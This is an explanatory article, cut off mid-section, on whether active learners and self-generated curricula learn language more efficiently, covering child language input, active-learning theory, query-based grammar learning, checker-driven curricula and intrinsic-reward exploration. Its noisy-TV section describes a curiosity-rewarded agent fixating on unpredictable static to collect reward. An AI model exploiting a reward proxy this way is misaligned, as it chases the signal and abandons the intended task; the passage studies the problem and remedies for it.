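# Active exploration and self-generated curricula: do agents that choose their own training experience learn language more efficiently?

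## Passive learners, active learners and how efficiency is counted

An active learner is a person, animal or machine whose state or actions determine which examples it gets next, such as a toddler who points at a dog and waits for the word, or a robot that opens a drawer to see what is inside. A passive learner gets examples that somebody else fixed in advance or drew at random. In *Active Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on the psychology of the subject, Ruggeri (2026) defines active learning by the learner's agency and traces the idea from the classrooms of Maria Montessori and John Dewey to present-day mathematical models of how people seek information. A self-generated curriculum is the order and mix of examples that results from a learner's choices.

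Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do most of their learning passively. Developers collect a huge amount of text, shuffle it and train the model on it. Researchers in machine learning and child language want to know whether a model would need less text if it influenced which text it was trained on.

### The gap between children and models

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. They hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and so fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), a report on a yearly competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range, from about 100,000 words a month in homes with little talk to a soft upper bound of about a million,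 which comes to between 16 million and 156 million words over thirteen years.

By comparison, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, cite the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and are often shorter than a word. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a nominal rate of 1.3 tokens per word, which makes 15 trillion tokens about 11.5 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears. At 30,000 words a day, the rate *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses for such conversions, a child would need over a million years to hear them all.

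That ratio overstates how much data a model needs to learn grammar alone. Llama 3's corpus is 17 per cent computer code and spans many languages, and Meta wanted the model to do much more than produce well-formed sentences. Wilcox and colleagues report that some of the best models in the first BabyLM competition, trained on 100 million words or fewer, came within a few percentage points of people on tests of grammatical acceptability. The winning design was a passive learner, so a better architecture and training recipe had closed much of the gap in grammar without letting the model choose its own data. Fluent, sensible talk is harder to get from so little data. Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), says that when somebody trains GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid."

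Children's ability to choose their own experience may explain only part of the remaining gap between children and models. Some developmental psychologists lean towards this explanation. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* presents a framework by Caroline Rowland, Gert Westermann, Padraic Monaghan and others in which acquisition is an active, ever-changing process. Frank's 2023 article offers three explanations, any or all of which could be true. Evolution may have equipped infants with knowledge or constraints before they hear a word. Children also see, touch and taste the things that people talk about. And much of their language comes from social exchanges in which they take part. Choice is part of this third explanation, but so is adults' tendency to simplify their speech, which might help even a child who chose nothing. Frank adds that part of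 the gap may be an artefact of testing, since experimenters give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models hard ones.

Frank (2026) proposes a newer, competing model in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to *t* raised to the power κ, where *t* is the child's age. If κ is 1, every hour of speech counts the same and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by roughly 1,550. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding exponent stayed near 1.

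Unlike models, children seem to learn more from each word of input as they grow. Frank's possible causes are better memory, faster processing, and the use of language already learned to work out new language. None of these requires children to choose their own input. Older children may also choose better, but we can't separate that effect from the others using a curve fitted to vocabulary reports.

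### Two training loops

A language model is trained to predict text by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives "milk" a probability of one in eight after "the baby drank her", the surprisal of "milk" is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, or 3 bits. At a probability of one in two, the surprisal would be 1 bit. The loss is the average surprisal over a batch of text. After each batch, the training program calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, would affect the loss, and adjusts them all in the direction that lowers it. The learner is passive in the sense that its errors don't affect which batch it gets next.

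The loss falls along a fairly regular curve, which Frank writes as

L = E + B / D^β

Here D is the amount of training data, E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no learner can remove, and B and β are constants that researchers fit to results. If β is 0.3, an illustrative value, each doubling of the data removes about 19 per cent of the remaining loss above E. The second doubling requires twice as much new text as the first and reduces the loss by less. A learner that chooses its data well might beat this curve, and there are theorems on how much choice can help in principle.

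A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, acts on its environment as it learns. At each step it is in some state, such as a camera image of a table. Its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state, produces an action such as moving the arm left. The environment returns a new state and a number called the reward, perhaps 1 if the cup has landed in the bowl and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely. Because each action affects which state the agent sees next, the agent is an active learner whether or not anyone designed it to explore sensibly.

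Researchers can also use the second loop to control the first, with an agent that acts by choosing text. *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (ter Hoeve, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A teacher program had 100 artificial sentences, half written with the letters a to j and half with k to s, and could pass ten to a student language model. The student trained on those ten for 400 updates, then took an exam of only unseen a-to-j sentences. The teacher's policy was a small network that scored each sentence, its action was choosing the ten, and its reward was the student's exam result. The teacher learned to send a-to-j sentences. The student learned passively during each lesson, although its results affected which sentences later students received.

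### Four kinds of choice

The word "active" covers several different kinds of choice a learner can make. In the oldest use in machine learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. Suppose a program is learning to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It has 10,000 unlabeled sentences, and there is enough money to pay a linguist to judge 200 of them. The program can select the sentences it is least certain about and leave out the obvious ones. The text is already available, so the saving is in the linguist's time.

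A learner that can choose only the order of its training data has less freedom than one that can choose the data itself. For example, a model might have to read all of a thousand storybooks but be allowed to start with those whose next words it can nearly predict. By the end, it has read the same books as a model that received them in shuffled order, so any benefit has to come from the sequence. A human designer can also set the sequence by hand, for instance from short sentences to long ones, but that is a curriculum for a passive learner because the learner's progress doesn't affect it.

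An agent with a body, real or simulated, chooses where to go and what to do. A robot in a kitchen opens a drawer, finds a spoon, and hears its owner say "spoon". It has no list of drawers and words to pick from, so it has to act to produce the example. While it is at the drawer, it misses whatever it could have learned at the window. A bad choice can do more harm than a wasted question, since an agent that always stays in the kitchen won't hear the word "bed".

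An agent has the most freedom when it creates its own tasks. The same robot might set itself the goal "put the red cup in the blue bowl" and then try to achieve it. A text model might write a puzzle and attempt to solve it. This frees the agent from a fixed pool of tasks, but no outside check guarantees that a task is solvable or worth solving.

### What a saving is a saving of

Sample efficiency is performance per unit of training experience, and comparisons go wrong in the choice of unit. Psychologists use "efficiency" differently. Ruggeri uses it to mean how informative a learner's choices are, and uses "effectiveness" to mean how accurate the outcome is, so a child can ask informative questions and still end up with the wrong answer.

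A machine learner's efficiency can be measured against at least five quantities. Words received matter when text is scarce, as with a language that few people write. Labels matter when an expert has to supply them. Interactions, meaning single exchanges with a world or a partner, matter when they wear down a robot's joints or try a caregiver's patience. Words the learner produces matter because someone or something must answer them. Computation costs money and uses electricity, and it includes the work of choosing experience and of any teacher.

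In this invented example, which learner is more efficient depends on what is counted. Two models both reach 80 per cent on the same grammar test. The passive one trains once on 10 million words. The active one scores each word in a pool of 40 million by how much it would probably learn from it, then trains once on the 4 million with the highest scores. Scoring a word takes one unit of computation and training on it takes three, because training also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights.

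| Count | Passive model | Active model |
|---|---|---|
| Words trained on | 10 million | 4 million |
| Words processed at all | 10 million | 40 million |
| Computation, in units | 30 million | 52 million |

The active model does better by a factor of two and a half on the first row and worse on the other two, so it could accurately be called either more or less efficient. The first row doesn't show that the method would suit a language with only 4 million words of text, because the model needed 40 million words from which to choose its 4 million.

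Now suppose that a teacher model ten times the size writes the 4 million words on request. No pool is needed, but at ten units a word, writing them takes 40 million units, and the total is again 52 million. This excludes the training of the teacher.

Real studies also leave out items of this kind. ter Hoeve and colleagues define success as good performance with a fixed, low number of bits sent to the student, and by that measure ten sentences is very little. But the teacher found its strategy by training many earlier students, each for hundreds of updates, and using their exam scores. It also started from a language model already trained on similar sentences. Someone who needed only one good student would have done better to give it all the a-to-j sentences.

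Repetition also complicates the count. The current BabyLM rules, in Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, limit the words a model receives and generates but not computation. A model may go through a corpus of 100 million words ten times, for a total exposure of a billion words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, object that a child hears each sentence once. The organisers reply that people can go on learning from remembered speech, though they judge hundreds of repetitions implausible. Both sides have a point, but in practice "100 million words" measures the size of the corpus and gives little indication of how much text the model processed.

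### Two controls

Even with the unit settled, a good score from an active learner does not show that choosing helped. It should first be compared with the score of a learner that chooses at random from the same pool, with the same number of words and passes and the same settings. Without this comparison, we can't separate the effect of choosing from that of a better training recipe or a flat loss curve. With β at 0.3, discarding 60 per cent of the data at random raises the excess loss by only about a third, so training on a randomly thinned corpus can already look data-efficient.

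ter Hoeve and colleagues ran this control. They measured the student's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is hesitating between, so that lower is better. Ten random sentences gave an average perplexity between 161 and 743, depending on the random seed. Ten sentences drawn only from the exam's alphabet gave between 15 and 69. That is a wide gap, on a task where half the pool was useless by design.

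A random control shows whether the selected data were better than average data, but not whether the learner had to select them itself. To test that, researchers use a yoked control, a passive learner that receives exactly the experiences an active learner chose, in the same order. In the earlier invented grammar test, suppose that the active model scores 80, a model with 4 million random words scores 74, and a yoked model scores 78. Of the active model's six-point lead over the random control, four points come from the selected data and two depend on how well the choices suited the particular learner that made them.

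A yoked model that starts from the same weights as the original and trains in the same way will end up identical to it. The yoked model therefore needs a different starting point for the comparison to be informative. No two people start alike, so a yoked child gets answers to questions that suited somebody else. If the first child asked about cups, a second child who already knows "cup" but not "spoon" wastes a turn. The yoked child also misses out on the ways control can help apart from providing better material, which Ruggeri says include better-timed attention and closer monitoring of one's own knowledge. A yoked learner that falls behind may do so for either reason, and telling them apart takes a further condition, such as pairing children who know the same words.

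If the yoked learner does as well as the active learner, engineers can save the selected data and train every later model on it, so they only have to select it once. The same result would weaken the claim that children learn quickly *because* they choose, since a child would have learned just as well from an attentive parent who picked the same words at the same moments.

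## How much data choosing can save in theory

The syllables "ba" and "pa" differ mainly in the delay between when the lips open and when the voice starts. Suppose a single cut-off in this delay separates them, and a learner has to find it. Recordings are free, but a listener charges to label each one. The number of labels the learner needs depends on ε, the share of sounds it may still get wrong.

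A passive learner requests labels for random recordings and needs about 1/ε of them. With far fewer, there is a good chance that none falls close enough to the cut-off to locate it accurately. For ε = 0.001, that means on the order of 1,000 labels. An active learner collects 1,000 unlabelled recordings, sorts them by delay and asks a listener to label the middle one. If the listener hears "pa", the cut-off must lie at a shorter delay, so the learner can label the 500 recordings with longer delays itself. Each further request halves the number of recordings still unlabelled. After log2(1/ε) requests, here about 10, the learner has found the cut-off. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the same example with a million labels, which binary search reduces to about 20.

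To cut its error tenfold, the active learner needs three or four more labels, while the passive learner needs ten times as many as before. Theorists call this an exponential saving in label complexity, the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given error. Both learners still need the same 1,000 recordings.

### Where the saving shrinks

A small change to the problem can remove the saving. Suppose the positive sounds lie between two cut-offs instead of above one, and this interval holds only 0.1 per cent of all sounds. It could be any of 1,000 separate slices. Each "no" from the listener rules out only one slice, so the learner asks about 500 questions on average before it hears a "yes". Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no way of choosing the questions does fundamentally better. If the interval instead holds 20 per cent of sounds, the learner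 needs about five random questions to find it, then two binary searches of ten questions each to locate its ends.

The saving therefore depends on the correct answer, which the learner doesn't know when it starts. A grammatical exception that appears once in a thousand sentences is like the thin interval, because a learner with no idea where to look won't find it much sooner by asking.

Mistaken labels are a second difficulty. If the listener mishears the first recording, binary search throws away the half that contains the cut-off and never returns to it. A careful learner has to ask about the same region repeatedly. Dasgupta compares the costs using ν, the error of the best rule the learner could possibly choose, and d, a measure of how rich its set of candidate rules is. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the two label counts are:

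passive: d/ε + dν/ε²

active: θ(d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)

Here ε is how far the learner's error may exceed ν. If d = 1, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the noise terms are 1,000 labels for the passive learner and 100 for the active one, before multiplying by θ. For ε = 0.001 they are 100,000 and 10,000. The active learner's term is ten times smaller in both cases, so its advantage no longer grows as the target gets stricter. No algorithm can remove the noise term in general, because for any set of candidate rules there is some distribution of data on which every active learner needs these extra labels.

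The multiplier θ, called the disagreement coefficient, depends on the candidate rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of sounds. It is the share of sounds on which any of these rules disagree, divided by r, at the value of r that makes this ratio largest. With a single cut-off, the rules disagree only on sounds within a share r on either side of the best cut-off, so θ is 2. With an interval holding 0.1 per cent of sounds, a rule that places a much smaller interval anywhere else on the line differs from the best one on only slightly more than 0.1 per cent of sounds. The candidates therefore disagree on nearly all sounds, and θ is at least about 1,000, which cancels the gain.

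A learner can come fairly close to the largest possible saving without knowing in advance how large it is. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, give a method for noisy labels that needs at most about log|H| times as many labels as the best possible strategy, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. With 1,000 candidates, that is a factor of about ten. They also prove that doing better is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can.

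The active learner can even end up worse than the passive one if none of its candidate rules fits all the data. In an example from Dasgupta, sounds fall into four groups along a line, holding 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the total. The first group is negative, the second positive, the third half negative and half positive, and the fourth positive. The learner can only choose a single cut-off. Its first few random labels probably come from the two big groups, so it guesses a cut-off in the middle, inside the third group. If it then always asks about the sound nearest its current cut-off, it stays within the third group. It never asks about the second group and gets all of it wrong, which leaves it with an error of 5 per cent. A passive learner with enough random labels would find the cut-off just after the first group, which has an error of only 2.5 per cent.

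The learner can avoid this problem by keeping every cut-off that the labels still allow and asking about any sound on which those cut-offs disagree. It then asks about the second group as well. This is slower than always asking about the most uncertain sound, but in favorable cases the saving is still exponential.

### Identifying a language from examples and from questions

A child learning grammar has a harder problem than the learner in the sound experiment, because almost everything it hears is a positive example, a sentence that belongs to the language. In 1967 E Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out from positive examples alone. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) describes his model as a game. An adversary picks a language from a list that the learner knows, then presents its sentences one at a time. It can use any order but must eventually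 present every sentence. After each one, the learner names a language from the list. The learner has identified the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

Gold proved that no learner can do this for the regular languages, the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading a string from left to right. Take the languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, and the language of all strings of a's. The adversary repeats "a" until the learner names {a}, which it must eventually do because {a} could be the answer. Then the adversary adds "aa" and repeats it until the learner names {a, aa}, and so on. If the learner ever stops updating, it fails on a finite language. If it never stops, every string of a's eventually appears, and the learner keeps changing its answer without settling on the infinite language.

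In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success, which *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) restates. Each language on the list must have a finite "tell-tale" set of its own strings that no smaller language on the list contains. The language of all strings of a's has no such set, because any finite collection of its strings fits inside one of the finite languages. The basic problem is that no positive example contradicts a grammar that allows too much, although positive examples can show a learner that its grammar is too narrow.

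Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) avoids the problem by letting the learner ask questions. In a membership query, the learner asks a teacher whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is right or returns a counterexample, a string on which it is wrong.

Suppose the target is the set of strings over a and b with an even number of a's. The learner first asks about the empty string and the two single letters. The answer for "a" differs from the answer for the empty string, so the two strings must lead to different states. The learner then asks where each letter leads from that second state.

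| String | In the language? | What the learner puts in its machine |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | The start state accepts |
| a | no | From the start, a leads to a second state, which rejects |
| b | yes | From the start, b leads back to the start |
| aa | yes | From the second state, a leads back to the start |
| ab | no | From the second state, b stays in the second state |

The machine is complete after five membership queries, and one equivalence query confirms it. The learner has assumed that two strings lead to the same state if their answers match so far, and the equivalence query tests that assumption. If the rule had been "a number of a's divisible by four", the teacher would have answered "no" to "aa". The learner would have built a machine that rejects every string containing an a, and the teacher could have returned "aaaa" as a counterexample. L* then adds tests that separate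 the merged states. For a language that needs n states, L* makes at most n equivalence queries, and the number of membership queries grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

Membership queries alone are not enough for this efficiency. If a language over a two-letter alphabet contains only one string, 20 letters long, a learner that can only test strings might need up to 2^20 tries, about a million, to find it. This is the same problem as with the thin interval. With an equivalence query, the learner can propose the empty language and get the missing string at once.

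Few teachers could compare a learner's entire grammar with the right one, but random checks can do nearly as well. The learner uses its grammar to judge whether random strings belong to the language, and someone checks each answer. A grammar that errs on more than one string in 1,000 has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 checks. The learner needs many checks, but each is simple, and it has to revise its grammar only when one fails.

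### Checking often and demonstrating rarely

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of labor to language models that reason. A model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. A teacher can demonstrate the full chain, but this takes much more effort than having a checker judge whether the final answer is right. The model's own failures determine which demonstrations to request, so the curriculum is self-generated.

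Their algorithm, AutoTune, works in rounds:

1. It divides the prompts into batches, one for each round.
2. In each round, the models trained so far answer the prompts in the new batch, and the checker marks their answers.
3. The algorithm samples prompts from the batch, favoring those where one more correct vote would do most to secure a correct majority in the end. It mostly skips prompts that nearly all the earlier models got right.
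4. The teacher demonstrates only the sampled prompts, and a new model trains on those demonstrations until it is right about three-quarters of the time on prompts of that kind.
5. After the last round, all the models vote on each answer.

Each round needs roughly the same number of demonstrations and removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of rounds grows as log(1/ε). If Π is the set of models that training could produce, the passive method needs about log|Π|/ε demonstrations and AutoTune needs about log|Π| · log(1/ε). Both methods need about log|Π|/ε prompts. The table uses log|Π| = 100, with logarithms to base 2 and constants omitted.

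| Error allowed | Prompts, either method | Demonstrations, passive | Demonstrations, AutoTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 660 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Constant factors matter when the accuracy target is modest. AutoTune's formula for the number of rounds multiplies log(1/ε) by 16 and by another constant, which the proof requires only to be large. These factors would eliminate the saving in the first row of the table. The theorem describes how the amount of data needed grows as the target gets stricter, and does not predict a particular saving in a real training run.

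Because the learner has a checker, the result needs no assumption about how hard the prompts are or how they are distributed, even though this seems to conflict with Dasgupta's thin interval. If the model always answers "no" and the right answer is "yes" for 1 in 1,000 prompts, the checker will expose the error after about 1,000 checks, and the teacher then demonstrates one prompt instead of 1,000. For a yes-or-no question, a verdict of "wrong" reveals the right answer, so the learner in effect gets all 1,000 labels through checks instead of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues say their problem is not a special case of active learning, because the checker supplies extra information.

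They also assume that the checker never errs and that some model in Π gets every prompt right. The version in the table assumes, in addition, that each prompt has only one right answer and that models always give the same answer to the same prompt. For models that answer with some randomness, the basic guarantee weakens to being right at least 60 per cent of the time on all but a share ε of prompts. These guarantees cover only the final answer. If the whole chain of reasoning has to match the teacher's, the number of demonstrations again grows as 1/ε, because the checker can't detect mistakes in the intermediate steps.

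A separate theorem covers reinforcement learning, where there is no teacher. The learner starts from a reference model that produces the right chain of reasoning with a probability of at least 1/C on every prompt. It generates many attempts, keeps those whose answers the checker accepts and trains on them. It needs about C · log|Π|/ε attempts without a curriculum and about C · log|Π| · log(1/ε) + log|Π|/ε with one. For C = 50, log|Π| = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 5 million attempts versus 150,000. With the curriculum, a weaker reference model increases the number of attempts needed early on but hardly affects the number needed for the last gains in accuracy. If the reference model never solves a prompt, the method has nothing to train on for that prompt and skips it.

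### Learners that divide up their own problems

AutoTune picks from a fixed set of prompts. A sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), studies a learner that makes shorter problems out of long ones. The task is to predict a machine's final state after it has read T letters. For the machine that checks for even numbers of a's, this means predicting whether a long string contains an even or odd number of a's. The learner isn't given the machine's rule, but each query gives it the state after any number of letters it chooses.

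If T is 65,536, a passive learner that asks for the state after every letter makes 65,536 queries per string. The active learner can instead cut the string into 256 blocks of 256 letters and ask only for the states at the boundaries. Each block is a shorter problem of the same kind, with known starting and final states. A model that solves blocks can solve the whole string by passing the final state of each block to the next. Errors add up across blocks, so to get three-quarters of whole strings right, the model can fail on at most about 1 block in 1,024. AutoTune reaches that accuracy with few queries by concentrating on failures.

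Splitting once makes the number of queries grow as √T instead of T. The full algorithm keeps splitting, here from 65,536 letters to 4,096, then 256, 16 and 1, so the number of queries grows more slowly than any fixed power of T. By contrast, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that any learner that asks for complete sequences of states needs a number of queries proportional to T in the worst case, and they cite the same lower bound for learners that ask only for final states.

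The paper applies the result to regular languages, but with an oracle that reveals much more than the one in L*. Angluin's learner finds out only whether a string belongs to the language. Here the learner sees the machine's internal state, which for a person would be like seeing a speaker's mental state halfway through a sentence. The paper acknowledges that this may seem contrived and offers a reinforcement learning version, in which the learner guesses the state and a checker only confirms or rejects the guess. The reference model then needs to be competent only on short blocks. If it solves each block half the time, it will get 20 blocks in a row right about once in a million attempts. With a check at the end of each block, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

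### Generating sentences without identifying the language

A learner can produce valid sentences without knowing which language they come from. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) illustrates this with sets of whole numbers, including negative ones. One possible language contains every whole number, and each of the others contains every whole number from some starting point upwards. A learner that has seen 7, 12 and 9 can safely say 13, because 13 belongs to every language that contains those three numbers. But it can never be sure whether the language starts at 7, starts at a lower number such as −40, or has no starting point.

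Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced this task in 2024 and called it language generation in the limit. From some point on, everything the learner outputs must be new and belong to the language. They proved that a learner can do this from positive examples alone for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection that can be written as a list. That includes the regular languages, which Gold's learner cannot identify.

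However, a learner can pass the test of generation while producing only a small part of the language. A child who used only a few safe sentence patterns would pass, for example, but would not have learned English. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can come to generate the whole language only where it could also have identified the language. Allowing the learner to miss a finite number of strings makes the task easier, but the task remains impossible for the regular languages.

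Examples alone are enough for generation, but Mansouri and colleagues find that membership queries let the learner settle on a fixed set of outputs. Suppose the language is either all positive whole numbers or all of them except one. From examples alone, no learner can both settle on a fixed set and be sure of ending up right, because the set might contain the missing number and the examples would never reveal it. With queries, it can output the even numbers while asking whether 2, 4, 6 and so on are in the language. If the answer is ever no, it switches permanently to the odd numbers.

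A learner that asks queries can't always tell when it has succeeded. If the language contains all the positive whole numbers, the answer is "yes" every time, but the next number could still be missing. Mansouri and colleagues prove that this limit applies even to some collections whose languages a learner could identify from examples alone.

A learner can also need fewer teacher-selected examples to generate from a language than to identify it. In one family of languages, each language contains either all strings over two letters or all of them except one string shorter than ten letters. The learner has to see all 1,023 of the short strings to identify the full language, but it needs no examples to generate from it, because strings of ten or more letters belong to every language in the family.

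*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) calculates how many examples guarantee correct generation when the list of candidate languages is finite. Membership queries, which ask whether a string belongs to the language, can reduce this number for languages whose machines never return to a state once they have left it. For five such languages with a two-letter alphabet and three states each, two queries reduce the number of examples that is enough from 2,048 to 128. For context-free languages, which allow phrases to nest inside phrases as they do in English, no computable formula gives the number, with or without queries.

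All of this also assumes a learner that remembers every string it has seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) points out that neither people nor language models do.

### Who answers the questions?

A child learning words can make something like a membership query. A toddler can point at a fox, say "dog?" and hear "no, that's a fox", which both rejects the guess and demonstrates the right word. This works less well for grammar. If a child says "I goed outside" and the adult answers "Did you?", the reply doesn't indicate whether the verb was correct. "You went outside?" demonstrates the correct form, but the child has to notice that it was a correction. A child also can't submit its whole grammar to an adult for approval. The closest it gets to a counterexample is overhearing a sentence that its grammar forbids, which can reveal only that the grammar is too narrow.

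Gold's theorem leaves open the possibility that children can learn a language without asking questions. Peale and colleagues note that Gold also showed that any finite family of languages can be identified from positive examples. If evolution has limited children to a finite set of possible grammars, as in one version of Frank's explanation from innate constraints, listening could be enough in principle. Exact identification is also a stricter goal than the tests researchers give models. The passive BabyLM models that came close to people on grammar only had to prefer the right sentence in most cases.

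A text model trained to predict the next word can check each prediction against the text. The word that reveals a mistake is also the correct answer, so the model has no separate demonstrations to avoid. It can still save computation if scoring a sentence takes less computation than training on it. The larger savings in the theorems require a separate kind of help that is hard to provide, and an easy way to tell when to ask for it. Maths and programming have this, since a program can check a final answer, and some developers already train models on problems chosen by such checks. In ordinary conversation, a person or a teacher model would have to do the checking.

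Even a perfect grammar checker would cover only part of what a speaker has to learn. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, study a learner that has a flawless checker for valid mathematics and tries to produce the theorems mathematicians would value. They prove that the checker doesn't enlarge the set of cases in which the learner can learn to produce exactly those theorems. The learner still needs examples to learn which theorems are valuable. By analogy, a grammar checker would accept "the cup is a cup" along with sentences worth saying.

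A teacher model also makes mistakes, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave imperfect checkers as an open problem. If checking behaves like labeling, Dasgupta's bounds suggest that the exponential saving would last until the learner's target error approached the checker's error rate. After that, choosing data would save at most a constant factor.

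## Internal rewards for surprise, novelty, information gain and learning progress

The learners in these theorems could ask a listener, a teacher or a checker. A robot alone in a kitchen has nobody to ask, and it may have to complete a long series of correct actions before it gets any reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that researchers use to test exploration, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent that presses buttons at random may never score a point and so have no reward to learn from.

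An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The agent computes this number for itself at every step, for example from how surprising the latest camera image was, and adds it to any reward from outside:

r = r_outside + β · r_intrinsic

The constant β sets the weight given to exploration. The rest of the reinforcement learning loop stays the same, so the designer mainly has to decide what the intrinsic reward should measure.

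Many such agents contain a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, write down the reward that would ideally guide its training:

r = L(θ) − L(θ′)

Here L is the world model's average error over all the situations that matter, and θ and θ′ are the model's weights before and after it trains on a new observation. An agent that maximized this reward would always seek the experience that improved its model most. But the agent can't compute L, because it would have to test the model on all those situations after every step, and in an unfamiliar world it doesn't yet know what they are. Researchers therefore use substitutes that are easier to compute.

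### Prediction error and the noisy TV

One of the earliest substitutes is the world model's error on the latest observation. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) and summarized the idea in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). The part of the system that picks actions earns a reward whenever the world model's prediction is wrong, so it learns to seek situations that the model predicts badly. Training on those situations improves the model, and the reward disappears. The system then moves on to something it can't yet predict, an effect Schmidhuber called boredom.

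In the modern version, the reward is the surprisal of the next observation x′, given the current observation x and the action a:

r = −log p(x′ | x, a)

A language model's loss is the average of this quantity over words. With images, programmers usually have the model output a single prediction f(x, a) and use its squared distance from the real observation, ‖f(x, a) − x′‖². Either way, the agent needs only one world model and one comparison per step.

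*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Predicting features, a short list of numbers computed from each image, worked better. When the features came from a network trained to infer the agent's last action, the curious agent outscored a random one in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although it never received the points as a reward. In Breakout, knocking out bricks produces patterns that are harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging challenges in a helpful order. If so, these scores are partly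 due to a human-made curriculum.

If the robot's kitchen contains a television showing static, the world model can never learn to predict the next pattern of static. Watching it keeps producing reward, so an agent that maximizes this reward will stay in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber described the fault in his second 1991 paper, and *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) illustrated it with a robot watching television "snow" for hours.

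The numbers below, invented for illustration, compare prediction error with learning progress, the amount by which practice has reduced the error.

| Activity | Error before practice | Error after practice | Reward for prediction error, after practice | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an empty drawer (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching static (noise) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
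| Pushing a ball (learnable) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error chooses the static both before and after practice. The gap in error between the static and the ball even grows as the robot gets better at predicting the ball. If the robot is rewarded for learning progress instead, it chooses the ball until its error in predicting the ball stops falling. The reward then drops to zero, and the robot tries something else.

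*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) splits each observation into a part determined by the state of the world and the agent's action, and an independent random part, ε. More data can reduce uncertainty about the determined part (epistemic uncertainty) but not about ε (aleatoric uncertainty). Prediction error is the sum of the two. Learning progress is the difference between two prediction errors, so the irreducible part, which corresponds to E in the loss curve for language models, cancels out. Text contains a lot of this irreducible randomness, so a model rewarded only for surprisal would favor phone numbers and random misspellings.

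Some researchers kept prediction error as the reward but tried to exclude the television by using features that capture only what the agent's actions affect. Such features leave out a screen the agent can't control. But *Large-Scale Study* also tested a maze in which the agent controlled the television, so the static counted as something its actions affected. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control, and reports that these features were vulnerable to it.

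Schmidhuber's own solution was to reward improvement in the world model's predictions. He added a second network to learn how reliable those predictions were in each situation, then rewarded the agent for changes in that reliability. In a very small simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell at best ten times faster than with random exploration. Larger worlds needed larger networks, and measuring improvement in them took a lot of computation. This is one reason researchers developed signals based on novelty and disagreement.

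### Visit counts and random networks

An agent can do without a world model if it simply prefers places it has rarely been. With n(s) as the number of visits to state s, a common reward is

r = 1/√n(s)

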